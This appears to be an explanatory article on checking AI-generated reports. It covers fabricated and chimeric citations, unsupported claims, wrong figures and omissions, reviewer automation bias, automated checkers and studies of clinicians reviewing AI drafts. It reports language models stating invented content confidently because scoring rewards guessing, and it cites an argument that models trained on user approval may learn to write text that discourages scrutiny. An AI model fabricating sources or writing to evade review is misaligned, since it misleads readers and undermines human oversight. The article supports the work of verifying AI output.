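# Checking AI-generated reports: automated verification and human review

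## AI-generated reports, their errors and the ways of checking them

An AI-generated report is a document that informs other people and is written wholly or partly by a language model. It may be a consultancy study, a court brief, a clinical note, a police report, a scientific paper or a news summary. Using a model saves drafting time, but the draft may cite sources that do not exist, contain wrong figures or omit important facts. Organisations usually ask someone to review the draft before it goes out. Reviewers miss some errors, as they did when the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited works that did not exist.

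Software, people or both can check an AI-generated report for errors. Software can look up every reference in a long document, but it makes mistakes of its own. A person can judge whether a conclusion makes sense, but this takes time and knowledge, and double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved, as Axios pointed out in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The best choice depends largely on the kind of error and on which software or person is checking.

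### How a language model drafts a report

A language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts that text well (pre-training). They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find helpful (post-training). To draft a report, the model takes the user's request and any documents the user supplies, and produces text one word or part of a word at a time.

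This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence is true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content with equal confidence. The invented content is usually called hallucination, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact.

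In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) distinguish patterns that recur throughout the training text, such as spelling and grammar, from facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Models learn the patterns well but are more likely to get the isolated facts wrong. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from pre-training will give false answers about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A bibliographic reference combines both kinds of information. Its layout follows a regular pattern, but its author, title, volume and page numbers are isolated facts, so a model can format a reference correctly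 and still get its contents wrong.

Post-training removes many of these errors but not all of them, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame the remaining errors on how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Students bluff in exams for the same reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

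Most assistants that people now use for reports can also search the web, open documents and run calculations. A model with search can copy a reference from a database instead of predicting one, which removes one cause of invented sources, but it can still misread the source it finds. Sharpton and colleagues describe such tools as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it". Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations had become less common by early 2026. They add that systems still often made mistakes on complex tasks, and a long report with many sources is one such task.

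### Five kinds of error

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the errors. A hospital wants to know whether bed alarms, which alert nurses when a patient gets up at night, prevent falls. A consultancy uses a language model to draft a report for the hospital on a trial of the alarms.

The draft cites "Hartwell and Osei (2021), Night-time falls on surgical wards, *Journal of Ward Safety*". This is a fabricated reference, because neither the article nor the journal exists. A reviewer can only be sure of this by looking it up, since a fabricated reference looks the same as a real one, according to *Hallucination Categories*, AMWA Mid-America's reference card for medical writers. These references often enter a text when an author writes something they believe to be true and asks the AI for a citation to support it, as the researcher Maxim Topaz explained in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations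 in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Further down, the draft cites "Lindqvist and Moreno (2022), Bed alarms and night staffing, *Nursing Review*". Lindqvist wrote about bed alarms in a different journal, and Moreno wrote about night staffing in *Nursing Review*, but they never wrote anything together. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls this a chimeric reference. Each element is plausible and some come from real publications, but the combination describes a publication that does not exist. A reviewer can still catch the error by looking up the reference and comparing every field with the record, but will miss it by stopping once a search turns up a real Lindqvist and a real journal. A working identifier, such as the DOI that publishers assign to each article, is weak evidence that a reference is correct, since a chimeric reference can carry the identifier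 of the real work that it distorts.

A third passage reads "bed alarms cut falls by a third" and correctly cites a real article by Lindqvist. But Lindqvist measured only how quickly nurses reached the bed, so the article does not support the claim. To find this error, the reviewer has to open the article and look for a sentence that supports the claim, which takes far longer than confirming that the article exists. İlter insists on keeping existence checks and support checks separate for this reason. A tool that performs only existence checks will pass the Lindqvist citation every time.

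The draft says that falls on the trial wards dropped by 25 per cent, from 50 a month to 40. The correct figure is 20 per cent, because the reduction of 10 should be divided by the original 50, not by 40. A reviewer can find this kind of error by recalculating, which requires the underlying numbers as well as the result. Other wrong figures are copying errors. AMWA Mid-America gives the example of 23 per cent becoming 27, which is close enough to seem right, and advises comparing each digit with the source.

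The last error is an omission, a relevant fact that the report leaves out. The hospital put two extra nurses on the trial wards every night while the alarms were in use, and the draft does not mention them. This may be the worst of the five errors, because readers will credit the alarms with a result that the nurses may have produced. A reviewer could correct every reference and figure and still not find it. He has to know what is missing or check the hospital's records for what else changed on those wards. Unlike other errors, omissions also have no location in the text. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for testing software that detects hallucinations, marks the words where an answer contradicts its source or adds something unsupported. It labels answers that leave something out but marks no words in them.

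The line between an error and mere untidiness is less clear than these examples suggest. For instance, a draft may cite a real article but name the wrong journal. *CiteAudit* (2026) would count that citation as hallucinated, because it requires an authoritative source to match all of a citation's essential details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) calls a citation hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also find no corresponding publication, so this one would be inaccurate but not hallucinated. Two people using different definitions can therefore report different error rates for the same bibliography without either making a mistake.

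### Three kinds of human reviewer

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must read and approve machine output before anyone uses it. The term does not specify who that person should be, and the bed-alarm report shows how much the choice of reviewer matters.

The ward manager who ran the trial witnessed the events the report describes. She drew up the night rota, so she knows about the two extra nurses and may well notice on a first reading that the report omits them. A doctor correcting the note of her own consultation has the same advantage, as does a police officer correcting the account of an arrest he made. So does someone who wrote the source material, such as a journalist checking a machine summary of his own article. This knowledge does not help with checking the bibliography, because the ward manager has not read Lindqvist and would have to look him up like any other reader.

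A researcher who studies falls at another hospital is an expert, but she did not see the trial. She knows the literature, so she may be suspicious if she doesn't recognize "Hartwell and Osei". Sharpton and colleagues advise treating an unfamiliar citation in one's own field as probably fabricated. She may also doubt that alarms alone could reduce falls by a fifth. She cannot know about the extra nurses, though she may think to ask.

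The consultancy's director, who signs the report and answers for it, may have neither the ward manager's memory nor the researcher's training. He can judge whether the text is clear, orderly and plausible, but a language model produces text with those qualities whether or not the content is true. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a confident statement and a confident error look the same to readers outside their own field. Probably the most useful thing the director can do is ask who opened the sources and what they found.

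All three are open to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. Someone with this bias may leave the 25 per cent alone because the draft looks professional, or assume that a reference is sound because the checking software raised no flag. A seeded error, a known mistake placed in the text on purpose, can show whether a reviewer is really checking. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", which employers can use to spot staff who lean too heavily on AI.

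### Automated checkers

An automated checker is software, with or without a language model, that looks for errors in a text and flags them. The simplest kind looks up each DOI in the official registry and reports whether it resolves. A reference matcher searches bibliographic databases for the title and compares the authors, journal and year with the record. A language model can also judge a reference from its training alone. An agentic checker is a language model that runs its own database or web searches before giving a verdict. Claim checkers compare a sentence with a source and flag the sentence if the source contradicts or does not support it, an error that *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls context inconsistency. Arithmetic checkers recompute totals and percentages. Cross-checking asks models from different companies the same question and flags the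 points on which their answers differ.

Models that cross-check each other may make shared errors, meaning that they get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance. The same weakness affects any arrangement in which one model checks another's draft. Sharpton and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right, and disagreement as a good reason to look closer.

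Organisations can combine checkers in a cascade, where a check that needs few resources settles the clear cases and one that needs more handles the doubtful ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) build one in *HALLMARK*, a test of software that verifies citations. A rule-based program handles the references it can settle, and a language model with search tools handles the rest. A person can do the final check.

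Any checker should distinguish "not found" from "not checked". A database may be offline or may not cover theses and workshop papers, so a tool that reports every failed search as a fabrication will mislabel real work as invented.

### Measuring a checker

Four terms describe how well a checker performs, whether it is a person or software. Suppose the bed-alarm report has 100 references, of which 4 are fabricated. A checker flags 11 references, of which 3 are fabricated and 8 are sound.

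| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of items that are wrong before any checking | 4 of 100 |
| Detection rate | The share of real errors that the checker flags | 3 of 4 |
| False positive rate | The share of correct items that the checker wrongly flags | 8 of 96 |
| Precision | The share of flags that point to a real error | 3 of 11 |

This checker catches three quarters of fabricated references and wrongly flags only one sound reference in twelve, yet most of its flags are false alarms. Precision depends on how common the errors are as well as on the quality of the checker, so a tool can do well in a test full of errors and still waste a reviewer's time on a document that has few.

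### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with human reviewers can measure a detection rate directly, because the experimenter planted the errors and knows where they all are. They can also show whether a warning, more time or a software flag changes what people catch. Their weakness is that volunteers may not check the way reviewers do at work. A volunteer with nothing at stake may check less carefully than a lawyer whose name is on the brief, or more carefully because he knows that someone is watching.

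Tests of automated checkers work in much the same way, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison between tools, but they are a poorer guide to daily use. This is partly because the errors are often artificial, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their own test, and partly because the mix of correct and incorrect items is unrealistic. Nearly six in ten references in that test are wrong, a much higher share than any real bibliography should have.

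An audit counts the errors left in published documents. It is the best evidence of how many errors survive earlier checking, but it cannot show how many errors reviewers removed. Faults in the auditor's software can also distort the count. İlter warns that a program that extracts references from PDF files can garble them and then count them as fabricated.

Records from newsrooms, clinics and police forces show what reviewers do with drafts under ordinary time pressure. These records seldom include a list of the errors in each draft, so when a reviewer changes nothing, the draft may have been perfect or the reviewer may not have read it. Public failures prove that a particular error can get past a particular review, and often show how. They can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail, because the errors that reviewers catch don't make the news. Rules establish who must check a report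 and who is responsible for the result, but not whether anyone checked it. Surveys add what people say they do, though people may overstate how careful they are.

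## The two arguments and the arithmetic behind them

An organisation that has sent out a report with a fabricated reference can buy checking software or ask more of its reviewers. Engineers and psychologists worked out most of the arguments for both options decades before anyone drafted a report with a language model. They were studying power stations, cockpits and X-ray clinics, so not all of their reasoning applies to AI-generated reports.

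### The case for more automation

People are bad at looking for rare faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. A long bibliography is similar, since nearly every entry in it is sound. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer can take a break and an operator has to watch the dial as it moves. Even so, a reviewer probably gives the hundredth reference less attention than the first, whereas software runs the same lookup on both.

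Software can also check every item instead of a sample. Suppose a report has 150 references, 3 of them fabricated, and a reviewer has time to check 10 references picked at random. She has about an 81 per cent chance of missing all three fabricated ones. A program can look up all 150 for very little money.

The software doesn't need to be better than the reviewer to help. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied programs that mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays for the specialist who reads them. They point out that a second look catches random slips, because a tumour is less likely to be missed twice than once. It also catches systematic mistakes if different cases are difficult for the person and the program. A program that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful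 even if it did much worse on most of the others.

The same reasoning applies to a report's writer and its checker. A language model that invented the article "Hartwell and Osei" may also say that the article exists when asked, but a program that searches a registry of publications is unlikely to make the same mistake.

### The case for scepticism

Bainbridge accepts that plants need alarms but asks who will notice when an alarm stops working. The operator probably won't, because people do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plant managers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who has to tick a box beside every reference can do so without taking in the references.

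Operators who no longer control the plant by hand also get no practice, and Bainbridge argues that the knowledge this work requires develops only through use and feedback. The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them manually. Bainbridge reports a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Reviewers who learned to judge sources by writing literature reviews have a similar advantage over those who have only ever approved a machine's drafts.

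Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on how people rely on automated systems. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Most people who review reports have other work to do, so this condition is common. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise the review as finding that experts also show automation bias and that training or instructions have not prevented it.

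Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are writing about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. Someone who spends the day approving has fewer chances to look for evidence or consider another explanation, and so gets worse at both. The paper cites research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. This is a problem for anyone reviewing a report, because the citations themselves need checking. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, so the models may learn to write text that discourages scrutiny.

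This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from early studies and users' accounts of their own experience. The closest thing to a direct measurement is an observational study of colonoscopy, cited by Gan and Gan, in which doctors looked for growths that can become cancerous. After the clinics introduced AI assistance for some procedures, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Loss of skill could explain the fall, but so could less effort or a different mix of patients. Bengio and colleagues describe research on how AI use affects critical thinking as nascent, which seems fair.

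Sceptics also object that, after a failure, the blame can fall on people who barely controlled the automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the front of a car, which takes the force of a crash. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

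The consultancy director who signs the bed-alarm report could end up in a similar position. He cannot open 150 sources before a deadline, and he may see only the word "verified" beside each one. If the report is wrong, the client can blame him, but his signature will not have made it more accurate. Elish writes about who gets blamed and does not estimate how many errors such a person would catch. Her argument suggests that an organisation should not count a signature as a check unless the signatory had the means to check.

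Scepticism in this sense therefore involves changing how reviewers work, as well as warning them to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that reward quick approval, and to have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For a report, this would mean giving reviewers time to open the sources and some practice in finding errors without AI.

### How each side answers the other

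Advocates of automation can use some of the sceptics' evidence to support their own case. If training and instructions have not prevented automation bias, telling reviewers to be more sceptical probably won't prevent it either. Elish also says that the argument is not against automation itself, because highly automated aircraft have made air travel significantly safer overall. An airline that gave up its autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would lose that gain.

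Gan and Gan's paper gives some support to both sides. It models an organisation that uses an automated checker, which occasionally fails, and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. The figures are simulated, and the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it where practice costs more than it is worth.

| Share of errors the organisation detects | With the weakest checker | With the strongest checker |
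|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| At the moment the checker fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Average during failures | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| Average over the whole period | 85.0% | 91.2% |

Advocates of automation can cite the bottom row, which shows that the organisation with the strongest checker catches more errors over the long run, even counting the times the checker fails. Sceptics can cite the row for the moment of failure, by which time the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice and its staff catch about one error in five.

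How much this matters for a report depends on whether anybody notices the failure. If the reference database goes offline, the consultancy can usually send the report a day late, and Gan and Gan accept that an organisation which can safely delay may need little or no human reserve. A flight crew cannot pause in mid-air, so the lessons from aviation are probably too pessimistic for most documents. They fit better when a court deadline falls that afternoon, or when the checker fails silently, for instance by missing a kind of source it cannot find and not reporting it as unchecked.

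Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, and they want automated pre-checks for anything that requires no judgement. But they reply that an explanation or an audit log only helps a person who reads it closely, and heavy use of AI weakens that habit, so no interface will fix the problem for someone who has been approving drafts all day. Explanations and logs can also create trust that the tool has not earned. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework mainly for real-time human oversight, likewise argues that overseers stay capable only if organisations deliberately invest in training them.

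The two sides agree more on practical measures than in their slogans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's. Strigini and colleagues discuss the same order for X-rays, where the specialist reads the film alone and then looks at the software's marks. This protects the specialist's judgement, but it saves no reading time, and they doubt people would always stick to it.

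Mitchell and colleagues recommend seeding errors, but Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep the operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting it. A seeded error tests whether a reviewer checks independently of the software only if the software doesn't flag it, and to the reviewer that looks like a software failure. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should limit the loss of trust.

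Both sides agree that software catches some errors and that people check less carefully when they use it. They disagree about which effect is larger, which is an arithmetic question.

### How many errors survive two checks

Suppose a checker goes through a report, and a reviewer then reads the report with the checker's flags in front of her. An error survives only if the checker flags it and the reviewer dismisses the flag, or if both miss it.

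Let d be the checker's detection rate, a the chance that the reviewer dismisses a correct flag, and h′ the chance that she misses an error that the checker missed. Flagged errors make up a share d of the total, and a fraction a of them survive. Unflagged errors make up the remaining 1 − d, and a fraction h′ of them survive. The share of all errors that survive both checks is therefore

L = d·a + (1 − d)·h′

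Strigini and colleagues give the same equation, in different symbols, for the chance that a specialist with software misses a cancer. The equation does not assume that the person and the software work independently, since any influence one has on the other shows up in the values of a and h′.

The number to compare with L is h, the share of errors the reviewer would miss if she worked alone. In the example below, h is 0.30, a is 0.10 and h′ is 0.75. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any study.

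| | Weak checker (d = 0.60) | Strong checker (d = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then dismissed: d·a | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Unflagged, then missed: (1 − d)·h′ | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Surviving both checks: L | 0.36 | 0.165 |
| Surviving the reviewer alone: h | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The weak checker finds most of the errors, and yet the report goes out with more errors than if the reviewer had never seen the software. The strong checker cuts the number that survive almost by half. With these inputs the dividing line is a detection rate of about 0.69, which comes from setting L equal to h and solving for d:

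d = (h′ − h) / (h′ − a) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

A strong checker can make complacency fairly harmless. If the reviewer trusts it so much that she stops looking for unflagged errors, h′ is 1 and L is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, still well below 0.30. This may be the best argument for automation, but it depends entirely on a high d.

But d differs for each kind of error. A program that only looks up references has a d of 0 for omissions, so for omissions L equals h′. In the bed-alarm report, a column of green ticks beside the bibliography might make the outside researcher less likely to ask what else changed on the wards. The software would then reduce fabricated references but make the omission of the two extra nurses more likely to go unnoticed. A single detection rate for the whole report would hide this.

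### Why a reviewer misses more after a checker

In the example, the reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors when she works alone and 75 per cent of those that remain after the checker has run. Shared errors and complacency can both cause a gap like this, and they need different remedies.

Out of 100 errors, the weak checker misses 40, and the reviewer working alone would miss 30. If her misses are independent of the checker's, about 12 of the 30 errors she misses should be among the 40 it misses. h′ is then 12/40, or 0.30, the same as h, and L is only 0.18.

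Now suppose that the two find the same errors difficult. A chimeric reference with real authors and a working DOI might deceive both. If 20 of the reviewer's 30 misses fall among the checker's 40, h′ rises to 20/40, or 0.50, and L to 0.26. Strigini and colleagues express the overlap as a covariance, a measure of how far the two chances of missing an item rise and fall together:

chance that both miss = (1 − d)·h + covariance

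In this example, the sum is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The covariance is zero when the misses are unrelated, and negative when each check tends to catch what the other misses.

Finally, the reviewer becomes complacent. She takes the absence of a flag as reassurance, reads unflagged passages less closely, and misses 10 more of the 40 errors than she would have unaided. That brings h′ to 30/40, or 0.75, and L to 0.36.

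| Situation | h′ | L |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses, full attention | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Shared errors, full attention | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Shared errors and complacency | 0.75 | 0.36 |

In this example, shared errors reduce the checker's benefit, but the result is still better than the 0.30 the reviewer would achieve alone. With shared errors and full attention, she misses four fewer errors with the flags than without them, because she dismisses 6 of the 60 flagged errors but would have missed 10 of them alone. Complacency then makes her miss ten more, which leaves her worse off than with no checker. More generally, a reviewer who reads as carefully with the software as without it can do worse only if she dismisses flags on errors she would have caught by herself.

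Complacency on this scale is plausible. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, found that specialists without the detection software caught 46 per cent of the cancers it had left unmarked, while specialists with it caught 21 per cent. The effect also varies from person to person. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed 50 professionals' decisions on 180 mammograms and found that the software helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. The average effect across a team can therefore hide harm to its best reviewers' performance.

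To reduce shared errors, an organisation can choose a checker that works differently from its reviewers, even if it detects fewer errors overall. For example, a program might catch only 40 of the 100 errors, but these could include 25 of the 30 that the reviewer would miss. If she stays fully attentive but still dismisses a tenth of correct flags, 4 flagged and 5 unflagged errors survive. L is then 0.09, lower than the 0.165 for the strong checker with a complacent reviewer. Changing the software does little about complacency. To reduce it, the organisation has to change how people review, for example by having them read the draft before they see any flags.

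### How many flags are worth following

L counts only the errors that survive. A checker also flags sound items, and someone has to look into those as well.

Let p be the prevalence of errors and f the checker's false positive rate. Out of N items, N·p are wrong and the checker flags N·p·d of them. The other N·(1 − p) are sound and it flags N·(1 − p)·f of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

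precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The earlier report has 150 references, 3 of them fabricated, so p is 0.02. Suppose, again for illustration, that d is 0.90 and f is 0.15. On average the checker will produce 3 × 0.90 = 2.7 true flags and 147 × 0.15 ≈ 22 false ones. Precision is about 11 per cent, or roughly eight false alarms for every fabricated reference the checker catches.

Even if the checker caught every fabricated reference, its precision would rise only to 12 per cent. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.02 would raise it to 48 per cent. When errors are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate because nearly all the flags come from sound items. Prevalence matters just as much. If six in ten references were wrong, close to the share in Kim and colleagues' *HALLMARK*, the original checker would have a precision of 90 per cent.

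A checker with low precision can still be useful. The reviewer now has about 25 references to look up instead of 150, and the 125 unflagged ones contain on average only 0.3 fabricated references. If each lookup takes five minutes, she needs about two hours instead of twelve and a half. This is a real saving, provided that she investigates the later flags as patiently as the early ones.

After so many false alarms, the reviewer may dismiss correct flags, so false positives can affect L even though f does not appear in its formula. In the earlier example with the strong checker, she dismissed a tenth of correct flags. If she dismisses a quarter of them, L rises from 0.165 to 0.30, and the checker no longer helps her. If she dismisses half, L is 0.525. She might also delete a sound reference because the software flagged it, an error that neither formula includes.

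### What the evidence has to supply

Anyone deciding how to check reports needs real values for these quantities, preferably for each kind of error and each kind of reviewer.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| h, misses by a person alone | 0.30 | People checking reports with known errors and no software |
| d, the checker's detection rate | 0.60 or 0.90 | Software running on the same known errors |
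| a, correct flags dismissed | 0.10 | Reviewers' decisions on flags that are right |
| h′, misses among unflagged errors | 0.75 | Reviewers' results on errors that the software missed |
| Overlap between the two sets of misses | Covariance of 0.08 | People and software checking the same items separately |
| f, the false positive rate | 0.15 | Software running on items known to be sound |
| p, prevalence | 0.02 | A full check of drafts before anyone corrects them |

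The time that each check takes belongs beside these, since a reviewer with unlimited hours could open every source.

The hardest value to find is h′, because it requires a person, a checker and a set of errors that the checker is known to miss. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without the software, on cases they have not seen before, and counting false alarms as well as misses. Counting misses alone would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected everything. They also calculate that testing a reviewer on 100 items with errors and 100 without gives an estimate of ability too rough to show a small loss of skill from one period to the next.

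## Experiments with people who check machine output

A person who reviews an AI-generated report without the help of checking software misses some share of its errors. This share is h in the previous section's formula, and the worked example used a value of 0.30 for illustration. Researchers can measure h in experiments if they know where the errors are.

In the most relevant experiments, people edit text that a language model has drafted, but these experiments are few and small. In far more experiments, a person sees a machine's answer to a single question, such as whether a breast X-ray looks suspicious, and researchers record whether the person accepts it. These results are often alarming, but they apply to only part of a report reviewer's job.

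### Doctors who edited drafts

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a model that drafts discharge notes, the summaries that emergency doctors write when a patient goes home. Six emergency doctors first wrote notes by hand for 50 past cases from a hospital in Seoul. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases, in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

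The researchers audited the 50 drafts rather than planting errors, and found one invention, a note recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. This miss rate of one in six comes from a single error, so it is weak evidence of the rate across many errors. The doctors also had an unusual advantage, because each had written an account of the same patient shortly before.

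Six drafts left something out. The researchers found the same item missing from 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for those cases and concluded that the missing items were probably unimportant. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the doctors and the AI had both wrongly left out the same items. A doctor who would not have thought to write something down is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The audit did not check whether the doctors restored the missing items while editing, so it does not measure how often they caught omissions.

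Three other emergency doctors then rated all the notes without knowing which were which. They gave the untouched drafts slightly higher marks than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The handwritten notes came last on both. The gap between the drafts and the edited versions is too small to rely on, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the first 50 cases each rater saw. Editing usually removed the one invention but, if the gap is real, otherwise made the notes marginally worse.

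Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports. A radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. For half of the scans, each reader started from the usual template, which describes a normal chest. For the other half, they started from a draft that GPT-4 had adapted from the original report. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors, such as an invented or missing finding. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

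The readers left about 8 such errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and about 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could easily be chance. Their median time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts. Faulty drafts did not lead to visibly worse reports, which is encouraging, but only about 15 of the reports came from faulty drafts, so the experiment could have missed a considerable increase in errors. The paper also does not give the share of planted errors that the readers caught. Four of its seven authors also work part-time for a radiology AI company.

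The software in this experiment highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, which would have helped readers spot invented findings. Where a finding was missing, the draft contained only the template's ordinary wording and nothing was highlighted, so readers may well have detected the two kinds of error at different rates.

The value of a review also depends on the reviewer's own accuracy. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated AI drafts alongside other radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. They found a sentence that needed correcting in 12.3 per cent of the drafts and 11.0 per cent of the human reports. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a similar comparison in which readers accepted 70.5 per cent of AI reports and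 73.3 per cent of radiologists' reports. When an AI draft is about as accurate as the reviewer's own work, review helps most if the AI and the reviewer tend to make different mistakes.

### Checking a figure against its source

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a task that report reviewers often do. They showed 2,784 people, recruited online, ten tables each of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them so they could control the errors. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

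Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. Their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of cases in which participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that the definitions on the screen ruled out | 31% |

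In the earlier formula, h ranged from 0.18 to 0.69 within this single experiment. Even with the right table in front of them, participants missed nearly a fifth of the simplest errors. The hardest errors resemble the Lindqvist citation in the bed-alarm report, where the source is real but measures something other than what the draft claims. The participants were not accountants, and someone who knew the emissions rules would presumably have caught more. Lack of knowledge also produced false alarms. Participants judged one correct figure correctly only 21 per cent of the time, because it looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

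Beck and colleagues had no group that did the task without a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot separate automation bias from the difficulty of reading the tables.

### Advice on a single question

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the usual benchmark for machine advice, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong.

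*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports that when the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 82.3 per cent. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones in that case, at 24.8 per cent.

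Older experiments had similar results. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work on mammograms in which experienced doctors failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. In another study it cites, doctors interpreted heart traces more accurately than they did unaided when the computer's advice was correct, but far less accurately when it was wrong.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice when a system that had worked well started to fail. They ran a randomised trial with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a supposed AI. The researchers told participants that the system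 had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had set its answers in advance so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent on the first ten recordings to 58 per cent on the last. Half of them also answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. From the eleventh recording onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than people had done unaided. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

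The participants did not simply accept the AI's answers, which would have given them a score of zero on the last ten recordings. They also overruled some correct answers at the beginning, when the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent. The trial has two main limits. Everyone saw the stages of the AI's decline in the same order, and the last ten recordings came with images from a different heart, as an extra clue that something had broken. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much each change contributed to the result at the end.

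Other groups resisted bad advice better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants looked briefly at an aircraft and said whether it belonged to their own side or to an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

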